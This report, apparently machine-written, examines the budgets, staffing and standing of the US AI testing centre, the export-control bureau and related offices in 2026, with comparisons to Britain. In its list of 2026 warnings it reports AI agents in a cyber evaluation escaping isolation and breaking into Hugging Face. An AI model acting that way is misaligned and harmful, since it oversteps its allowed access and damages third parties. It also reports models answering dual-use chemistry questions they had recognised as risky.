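# Funding and staffing of the government bodies that verify or secure frontier AI development

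## What these bodies do and how their money and posts are set

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. A few public offices in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union test these models, enforce rules on the companies that build them, or try to keep hostile actors from getting AI chips and the finished models. The offices that governments created specifically for AI are new and mostly small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the American testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

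Whether $10 million is too little depends on the job, and public debate tends to run four different jobs together.

### Testing, enforcing, securing, verifying

Evaluation means testing what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its protections hold. CAISSI does this inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one product of this work, DualChem, which was built with the company Scale AI. It is a set of 600 dual-use chemistry questions, meaning that the answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it and found that models which recognised a question as dual-use still answered it in most cases. Nobody is required to act on this finding. The UK AI Security Institute does the same kind of work, and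 both bodies test models with the developers' consent.

Executive Order 14409 set up a separate, classified line of testing in June 2026. The departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security must build it, working through bodies that include the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). NIST has only a consulting role, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A model whose hacking ability passes a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides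 whether a model meets it, which leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch an error.

Enforcement needs a binding rule and a penalty. The Associated Press story compares CAISSI with the US car regulator, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets safety standards. CAISSI can only test, and it has stopped publishing the data. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is closer to the car regulator because the EU's AI Act gives it binding rules for developers of general-purpose models. US federal arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and that mandatory testing before release exists only in proposed bills.

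Securing chips and weights takes export licences, investigators and network defence. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.) The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. On 16 November, for example, Commerce issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). For network defence, the June order (Federal Register, 2026) required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and others.

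Verification means using independent evidence to check whether a developer or state is following a rule or agreement. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do this for nuclear material, but no comparable inspectorate exists for frontier AI. When President Trump asked leading AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, his administration did not say how it would monitor them, ABC News reports. Doubling CAISSI's budget would fund more tests but would not establish a way to monitor compliance.

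### The warnings of 2026

Stated urgency is what officials, legislators and developers say on record about how serious and how near a danger is. The list below gives the main statements for 2026 and the events that prompted them.

- In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, put it at 16 hours or more of skilled human work, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tests become unreliable beyond that length.
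- In June the White House wrote into Executive Order 14409 that the cyber abilities of advanced models "introduce new national security considerations".
- On 11–13 July AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, of which about 700 joined the attack.
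- On 1 September OpenAI, in *Path to Astra* (2026), named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Its first launch at the lower level, "High", dated from February.
- By 14 September Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, saying that the only one needed was a strong and smart president, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).
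- On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the risks, according to the Associated Press in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026).
- On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, in the words of another Associated Press report, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).
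- In November House members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues put at more than two dozen members. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers and would ensure continued American leadership.

The entries are not equally strong evidence. The July break-in had a victim and an outside investigator. The Critical label is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, and a company can gain from advertising how powerful its product is. Trump's remarks are about what government should do and don't include a competing estimate of the danger, and his own administration had issued the June order. The list does show when each event happened, and a budget decision made before an event cannot be a response to it.

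### From a warning to a working office

In a hypothetical case, Congress passes a law that creates a testing office and allows it up to $50 million a year. This law is an authorization, which does not itself let the office spend money. For that, the office needs an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a given sum, usually for one fiscal year (fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026). Congress appropriates $20 million, which pays for 80 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at $250,000 each for salary and overheads. One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two half-timers count as one. The president then requests $40 million for the following year, but October comes without a new appropriation. Congress instead passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running largely at last year's level, so the office still has $20 million and 80 posts.

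A continuing resolution leaves out money for new programmes by default, as Rosenberg (2026) explains in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*. The office would therefore have had no money if it had been new that October. Exceptions, called anomalies, must be requested.

This winter, members of both parties want to attach tighter chip export rules to the annual defence authorization bill. Those rules could give BIS new duties, but the staff to carry them out would still depend on the Commerce Department's appropriation.

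The whole chain from a warning to a useful result runs through a budget request, a committee bill, an enacted appropriation, a vacancy, a hire and a security clearance. The first delay comes from the calendar. By 30 April, when the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) appeared, the administration's request for fiscal 2027 was already public. It therefore answers nothing that happened in July or September. Its priorities are also lopsided:

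| | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS (export controls) | $235.0 million | $450.0 million | +91.5% |
| NIST (parent of CAISSI) | $1,847.1 million | $853.9 million | −53.8% |

The White House could have revised its priorities on 23 November, when it sent Congress a 12-page list of anomalies. Rosenberg highlights missile defence, submarines, the return to the moon, wildfires and the surveillance of biological threats. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a law firm's note on the same list, names more military items. Neither account mentions money for testing AI models.

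Congress can delay hiring further by passing budgets late. Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act for Commerce, Justice and science on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, which left agencies eight months of that year to advertise posts, choose candidates and bring in staff. Funding can also lapse entirely. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security, the parent of CISA, went without funding from 14 February to 30 April 2026, the longest lapse on record for a federal department, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). Mythos Preview was released during those eleven weeks.

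The US Tech Force, launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber talent for the government, had hired 10 employees by late May (Defense One, 2026). This sample is small and early, but it bears on how fast an agency can turn new money into staff and working programmes, which budget analysts call absorptive capacity. Senior posts are emptying faster than they are filled. CAISI hired a director in April, but he left within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The nominee to run CISA was still waiting for a Senate vote in early December.

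Anyone hired to work on the NSA's classified benchmark also needs a security clearance, which requires a background investigation before they can read the material. To get around this, the Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors, since they already have secure facilities and technical staff under defence contracts. The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost.

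Even a staffed office takes time to produce results. CAISSI and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025, but its first benchmark, DualChem, came out only after the centre was renamed in 2026.

Governments can move faster when they reassign people they already employ. The June order gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified testing process, and the White House finalised the voluntary framework for developers in August. Neither had to wait for a new appropriation. However, the work competes with what those employees were already doing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House did not release the framework, so outsiders cannot judge it.

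Britain and the EU have slower budget cycles, with fewer points at which funding could stop abruptly. The UK Treasury sets departmental limits for several years at a time, and the EU sets annual budgets within seven-year ceilings. Offices there are less likely to face a shutdown, but if a warning comes just after a budget settlement, they may wait longer for new money.

### Fiscal 2027 as of 4 December 2026

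None of the regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 has become law. The House cleared a continuing resolution on 1 September, as Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reported, and Trump signed it the next day. The resolution runs to 11 December. By 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve regular bills and the Senate had passed none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

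The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted its draft funding proposal for Commerce, Justice and science on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. According to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), the Senate will almost certainly never take up the committee's drafts in committee or on the floor, and they will instead be used in negotiations.

Almost everyone expects another stopgap funding bill. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, told reporters in November that "I'm not hearing anybody talking about actually getting the appropriation bills done" (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The disagreement is over how long the stopgap should last and what conditions to attach. The White House suggested 31 March. Some Democrats prefer January or February, because they take control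 of both chambers on 3 January and would like to write the final bills themselves. The Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee would still like a package that lasts to the end of September. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits* reported that by 2 December negotiators were closing in on late March, with limits on the war in Iran as the main obstacle. Senators of both parties sounded hopeful on 3 December, according to a Reuters report quoted in Political Wire's *Senators See Path to Deal to Avoid Shutdown* (2026), but they had not reached a deal.

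If the stopgap runs to the end of March and makes no exception for AI, the agencies will be funded for most of that winter at the levels Trump signed into law on 23 January 2026. Those levels predate every warning listed above. By the end of March they will be fourteen months old, twice the time OpenAI's models took to go from High to Critical.

### How to compare the sums

A dollar figure alone says little about whether an office can do its job, and each of the usual yardsticks has a flaw.

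Adjusting a budget for inflation shows whether an office can buy more than before. At 3 per cent inflation, a frozen budget loses about 14 per cent of its value in five years. A general price index will understate the loss if the office needs machine-learning engineers and computing time and these rise in price faster than other things. One-off items also distort the totals. The requested cut to NIST is 54 per cent overall, but the fiscal 2026 total includes $385.9 million for construction. The cut to NIST's main account for research and services is 42 per cent.

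Staff per supervised site or developer measures workload more closely, and works well for nuclear plants, which stay in one place and change slowly. AI developers are few, but each may release several models a year, so the ratio depends on whether developers or models are counted. An office of 60 people that supervises six developers with 30 models between them has ten staff per developer but two per model. Counting authorised posts also overstates the staff of an office that cannot fill them, while counting employees leaves out contractors.

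An office's share of the government's budget indicates its priority, but the share can change for reasons unrelated to the office. CAISI's $10 million is about 0.012 per cent of the $82.6 billion in the fiscal 2026 act for Commerce, Justice and science. The administration's request would cut the total for those agencies to $75.2 billion, which would raise the share of an unchanged $10 million by about a tenth without funding any more tests. A small share also does not prove neglect, since some necessary work costs little.

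Comparing oversight budgets with the supervised industry's spending is the best way to check whether the overseers are falling behind. The comparison exaggerates the gap when the industry spends mainly on buildings and chips. If a developer doubles its spending on data centres, the ratio of oversight money to industry spending halves, but testers may have the same number of models to test as before. Inspectors who had to count the chips in those data centres might have twice as much work, so the ratio is more informative for verification than for evaluation.

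## The United States centre that tests frontier models

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to assess the risks of AI systems, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium of companies and researchers. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) describes the team that the Commerce Secretary appointed in April 2024. Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, took charge of testing models for national security risks. Adam Russell came from the University of Southern California as chief vision officer, and the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich became senior adviser.

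In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the office's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a shift in purpose towards American competitiveness and flaws in foreign models, such as hidden backdoors. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. It took its present name, CAISSI, in the second half of 2026.

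### Three years at $10 million

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, that sum bought about 6 per cent less in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2024. The table compares the centre's funding with that of NIST's laboratory programmes, taken from the March and June 2026 editions of Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by NIST's budget office. The laboratory figures exclude earmarks, which are sums that Congress directs to particular local projects.

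| Fiscal year | Status | The centre | NIST laboratory programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Enacted | $10 million | $857.2 million |
| 2025 | Enacted | $10 million | $857.2 million |
| 2026 | Enacted | Up to $10 million | $843.9 million |
| 2027 | Requested | $27 million or $28 million | $729.2 million |
| 2027 | Proposed by House committee | Unconfirmed | $725.4 million |

The 2026 row says "up to" because Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but only a maximum for the centre. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement attached to the fiscal 2026 act, which gives "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million of that to expand the work through the centre. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reports that the same package directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities,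 so the centre's duties were growing without a guaranteed sum to carry them out.

Agencies also had to send Congress a spending plan by 9 March, 45 days after the act became law. On 27 March, almost halfway through the fiscal year, Gates and Szakal listed NIST's plan as still under review in the executive branch.

Reports that put the centre's budget at $15 million include part of a loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) adds the $10 million appropriation to half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which is spread over two years. The General Services Administration runs this fund to help civilian agencies upgrade their technology. Since May 2025 it has preferred full repayment, although it may accept less for urgent cybersecurity and IT projects, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*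 (2026). If the centre has to repay everything, the loan will cost it a full year's appropriation at the current level. The loan is therefore useful for buying computing equipment now, but a poor basis for funding permanent posts.

The $55 million sometimes given as the centre's budget covers all of NIST's AI work. The comparison with Britain also depends on which figure is used. The Associated Press used $10 million when it put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer put the British budget at "almost six times" the centre's, which is closer to the ratio that $15 million would give.

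### A larger centre in a smaller NIST

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to nearly triple the centre's budget. The June slides from Gates and Szakal show it rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing in July, gives a total of $27 million. Both documents list a $17.0 million increase for AI, so the briefing probably starts from a budget of $10 million rather than $11 million. The briefing also gives $56.0 million for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026, and neither document explains why this is $1 million more than the minimum Congress set.

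About $16 million of the increase is for new work. Of this, $11 million would go to testing American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for researching frontier models, publishing evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The request also includes 34 new posts for AI work. The new money comes to about $472,000 per post, nearly twice the $250,000 for salary and overheads in the hypothetical office described earlier. That would leave a good deal for computing and outside contracts.

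The budget request would cut the rest of NIST. Excluding earmarks, NIST's funding would fall by 28 per cent, from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million. With earmarks included, the cut is 54 per cent. The laboratory programmes would lose 14 per cent, quantum research $28 million and biotechnology $19 million. The biotechnology cut could affect the centre, which works with NIST's laboratories on biological security and may need to borrow their scientists.

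The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to its notice *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The committee rejected the deepest cuts to NIST but gave the laboratory programmes slightly less than the administration had requested. The committee's Democrats put the reduction from fiscal 2026 at $119 million.

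The centre's share of the funding in the two committees' drafts is still unconfirmed. The House figure would appear in the report accompanying the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), and the Senate figure in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, released in November. The Senate statement's opening summary lists AI research at NIST among the committee's priorities but gives no amount for it. The centre has no funding for the 34 posts while the continuing resolution lasts.

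### Two bills to make the centre permanent

No statute establishes the centre, so an administration can rename, move or close it without repealing a law. Bills in both chambers of Congress would establish it in statute.

H.R. 9363, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorize $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" for the number of duties in the bill and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed and that the figure would be clearer when the bill was ready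 for a full House vote.

Transformer's sources give a more procedural but compatible explanation, that House rules kept the committee from authorizing more than the $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to avoid anything that would "undermine future progress on the bill", and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment. The $20 million therefore shows what the rules allowed in June but is weak evidence of what members thought the work would cost. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million, but by July it had lost most Democratic support because of its limits on state AI laws.

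On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Obernolte told a hearing that the sum "truly needed" would be closer to $100 million a year. That is ten times the centre's appropriation and more than three times the administration's request. Neither he nor the committee has published a calculation to support the figure.

Senator Todd Young introduced the earlier Senate bill, S. 3952, on 26 February with one other Republican and two Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require NIST to establish the centre within 90 days and give it 17 functions. These include work on testing methods, cyber defence, and biological and chemical threats, but also on weaknesses in the chip supply chain, the use of AI against fraud, and a list of occupations that need more training. The section that establishes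 the centre does not specify a funding amount.

S. 3952 would leave the centre's powers as they are. Developers would supply information voluntarily, and a separate clause rules out any new enforcement authority. Only the company and the centre could see material that the company marks as confidential. The head of NIST could release aggregated findings with the names removed but would not have to, so even a permanent centre under this bill might publish no findings.

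### Recruiting from the companies it tests

NIST's budget slides and the House committee's briefing list funding and new posts but give no headcount for the centre. The best dated indication is from July 2026, when Transformer put the British institute's staff at more than three times the centre's. As a rough check, at $250,000 a post, $10 million would pay for 40 people and $15 million for 60, with nothing left for computing. The true number could be lower because testing needs computers, or higher if other parts of NIST pay some of the salaries. On those assumptions, 34 more people would be a very large expansion.

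The centre has to recruit from a small group of people whom AI companies also want. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told the July hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and proposed bringing them in for "tours of duty", limited periods of government service before they return to industry. This would make low pay easier to accept, but the centre would keep losing people just as they had learned the work, and some of its testers would expect their next job to come from a company whose models they were testing.

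The law can limit the centre's hiring even when it has money for salaries. H.R. 9363 caps the number of "critical technical experts", a special category of staff. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew this one too, because the right number was unclear. S. 3952 expands the authority to hire such experts.

Departures are harder to count than new posts. ABC News mentions departures besides those of the two directors but gives no numbers or names. Christiano was still head of AI safety in July, and Transformer reported that many in Washington rated the centre's technical staff among the strongest in the government. The fiscal 2026 package bars agencies from cutting more than 5 per cent of the employees or funding behind a programme without approval from Congress, but it does not prevent resignations.

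### A director for four days, then silence

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reported that this was partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. Chris Fall was leading the centre by the summer, but he then resigned. Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer whom the Senate had confirmed as head of NIST in May, became acting director. He therefore oversees the testing of frontier models while running all of NIST, a measurement agency that faces a proposed cut of more than a quarter.

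The centre became less visible over the same months. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 30 June in a letter to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. In the letter, published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Members of Congress asked more questions in August.

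The halt may have had a security reason. A detailed account of how well a model can hack could help an attacker, and the June executive order had just given cyber testing to a classified process run by other agencies. But the centre had earlier published serious flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone can download and examine, and it could still report on those while keeping findings about American models secret. The administration could also have withheld sensitive details and released the rest.

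Scale AI published the DualChem benchmark after the halt, so a company partner can evidently still release joint work. The public therefore depends on the companies for news of what the government's testers are doing.

### Was money the constraint?

There is a good case that the centre was underfunded. Its appropriation stayed the same for three years while models became far more capable and developers released more of them. Kratsios, Obernolte, Babin and Lofgren all supported more funding, and OpenAI asked for it. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations, including companies and universities, asked House appropriators in a letter to increase funding for NIST and the centre. These supporters have very different interests, and although they could all be wrong, the budget figures also support their view.

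A comparison with Britain also suggests that limited funding and staffing reduce the number of flaws the American centre finds. Developers describe how they tested a new model in documents called system cards or model cards. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The British institute has more testers, so it should find more flaws. But the difference may not be due to funding alone, because the British institute also has closer links to senior officials, and the American centre may have reported flaws to the companies privately.

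Several of the centre's problems in 2026 would have happened at any budget. Removing its director after four days and deleting a web page about testing agreements saved no money, and posting finished reports online would have cost almost nothing. The administration's April request included money for publishing evaluations of frontier models, but two months later the administration stopped the centre from publishing them. The centre lost its director, its publications and much of its standing in a year when the loan increased its funding by about half.

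The decisions on Anthropic's models are the best test of the two explanations, because the centre had already done the technical work. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. The centre appears to have tested the model in question days before it went offline, and Fall was briefed on its technical capabilities. Yet Transformer describes the outcome as a contest to influence the president among David Sacks, the former AI czar, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders, with Lutnick playing a smaller part. By that account the centre also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. A larger budget would not have given the centre's director a part in these discussions, though it would have paid for more thorough testing.

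This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and influence is hard to observe from outside. Tests run days before a decision might well have prompted it. But officials who wanted to rely on the centre would have had little reason to silence it that same month or let its leadership lapse.

A lack of political standing explains the centre's limited influence better than a lack of legal authority does. No law makes developers or other agencies act on the centre's findings, but the British institute has no regulatory powers either, and according to Transformer it has more influence over its government. Neither H.R. 9363 nor S. 3952 would do much to change this. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

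The centre's budget limits how many models it can test and how thoroughly, while its standing determines whether anyone sees or uses the results. The events of 2026 mostly concern its standing. Both also affect recruitment, since a researcher who is already giving up salary has less reason to join an office that cannot publish and has no permanent director. Some of the 34 new posts may stay empty if Congress funds them before those problems are solved.

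### Closer to the White House

The White House was involved in running the centre well before the autumn. CNA, the Singapore news channel, carried a report on 12 October that Lutnick had, six months earlier, invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with Commerce. That was around April, the month Burns was removed. By October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

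The move coincided with a wider reorganisation. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces the announcement. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles. Their task is to keep America ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests, and coordinate the government's dealings with companies, consumers and others.

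The announcement does not mention testing models, and its list of leaders does not include Kratsios, Cairncross or anyone from the Commerce Department. So the centre's senior staff would report to two officials outside the Force's named leadership, while the Force coordinates the government's relations with the companies whose models the centre tests. Clayton has called AI a "national security issue" and rejected calls to pause its development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

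Supporters of the arrangement told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This fits the evidence that the centre's low standing was the bigger problem. If presidential advisers make the decisions, a tester who works alongside them is more likely to be heard than one in a Commerce Department laboratory. Kratsios has already said he favours more resources, and Kupor's office could help with hiring.

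No new money for the centre has appeared yet. Six weeks after the planned move became public, the White House asked Congress for funding exceptions, and published accounts of the request mention none for the centre. OSTP, which Kratsios directs, has little money to share. Its budget is about $8 million, less than the centre's, and the administration requested no increase for fiscal 2027. Its 33 posts cover all of science policy. Any large increase would require an appropriation, and the request for one predates the move by six months.

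Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to run such institutions. The centre belongs to a cabinet department, so it was never legally independent, but a few layers of management separated its testers from the president's political advisers. The proposed reporting line would remove most of those layers. The worry has some basis, because the White House has already dismissed one director and the administration has stopped the reports. Under this arrangement, the centre's private advice could become more influential while outsiders lose any way to check whether officials followed it.

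The fiscal 2026 package barred agencies from shifting funds to relocate offices or employees without Congress's approval, but it is unclear whether that covers the reassignment of three officials or an informal reporting line. H.R. 9363 would commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into a separate agency within the department. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State instead, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome a finding that delays an American product. The Energy Department has national security facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it could offer some of the equipment the centre cannot afford.

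## United States agencies that guard chips, model weights and networks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is part of the Commerce Department, like CAISI, and has more than 23 times CAISI's budget. BIS decides which American goods with both civilian and military uses can be exported, and it pursues people who export them without permission. On 7 October 2022 it extended its controls to advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment.

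The totals below overstate what the government spends on keeping AI chips out of China, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has other duties. It also controls exports of some firearms, runs the investigations behind the president's tariffs and keeps software from foreign adversaries out of American cars. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 includes convictions of people who sent guns to Mexico and of a man who filed false papers for a stolen-car ring.

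### From $141 million to a request for $450 million

| Fiscal year | Status | BIS |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Enacted, before the chip controls | $141.0 million, plus $22.1 million in emergency money |
| 2024 | Enacted | About $190 million |
| 2025 | Enacted | $191 million |
| 2026 | Requested, and proposed by House committee | $303 million |
| 2026 | Proposed by Senate committee | $211 million |
| 2026 | Enacted | $235.0 million |
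| 2027 | Requested, and proposed by House committee | $450 million |
| 2027 | Senate committee draft | $414.2 million |

The 2022 figures come from *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, and the 2024 figure follows from the growth it reports since 2013. The chip controls, which BIS issued one week into fiscal 2023, did not bring a matching increase in resources. BIS's budget rose sharply in fiscal 2022 and 2023, but GAO found that BIS spent the money mainly on controls against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and on a new office that protects American information technology from foreign suppliers. That office took 104 of the 182 posts that BIS gained between 2013 and 2024. The licensing side had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although BIS processed 53 per cent more licence applications in 2023 than in 2013.

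The $191 million for fiscal 2025 may overstate what BIS could spend. Export Compliance Manager (2025) reports that White House budget director Russell Vought froze billions of dollars in emergency funding across the government that spring, and that the Senate Banking Committee took up BIS's budget. It also claims that the budget had not grown in nearly a decade, but GAO's figures contradict this.

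The administration asked for $303 million for BIS in fiscal 2026, an increase of $112 million. The House committee agreed (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), but the Senate committee offered an increase of only $20 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). The final act gave BIS an increase of $44 million, much closer to the Senate committee's figure.

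The committees are closer together for fiscal 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* matches the request, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft (2026) is within 8 per cent of it. The Senate draft would also let BIS keep $94 million until it is spent, which would help because BIS cannot hire everyone in one year. None of this money is available yet, because the continuing resolution keeps BIS near its fiscal 2026 level.

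*FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the testimony that the head of BIS gave to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July, gives the clearest account of what the increase would fund. The enforcement unit would grow from $122 million to $301 million and from 299 posts to 669. This growth accounts for 83 per cent of the increase and comes to about $484,000 per new post, close to the $472,000 in the request for the testing centre. Another $11.7 million would pay for 38 engineers and technical experts. About $20 million more would go to the tariff investigations, which exceeds the $17 million increase proposed for testing frontier models.

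Kessler said that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The request would make it 2.2 times as large, and no published calculation supports either size. GAO found that BIS last studied its overall workload in 2016 and stopped mentioning the resulting plan in its budgets after fiscal 2017. In 2024 BIS told the auditors that it had used a staffing model to work out its needs but did not give them the model.

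### Licences

Exporters apply to BIS for a licence to ship controlled items. BIS screens the parties against its watch lists and sends the application to the departments of Defense (now War), Energy and State, which each recommend whether to approve it. If they disagree, the case goes to a dispute process. In 2025 BIS handled about 30,500 applications and took 62 days on average, up from 60 in 2024. That is about 140 applications for each post on the licensing side, though some of those staff write rules and negotiate with allies instead.

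The law firm Miller & Chevalier's survey, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), reports that licensing slowed from the start of 2025 to June 2026 amid "significant personnel turnover" and a long government shutdown. The survey covers six more months than the BIS average does, so both accounts may be right.

Some of the delay comes from poor computer systems. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified site that few people in the other departments can open. Officials in those departments told GAO they had sometimes recommended denying a licence just to start the dispute process, because BIS would then have to share what it knew.

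### Checks abroad

An end-use check is a visit to a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as promised. A specialist in the United States picks a shipment, an embassy helps arrange the visit, and an export control officer inspects the goods. The officer then recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or "unverified". An unverified rating means that the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused to cooperate or could not be found at the address given.

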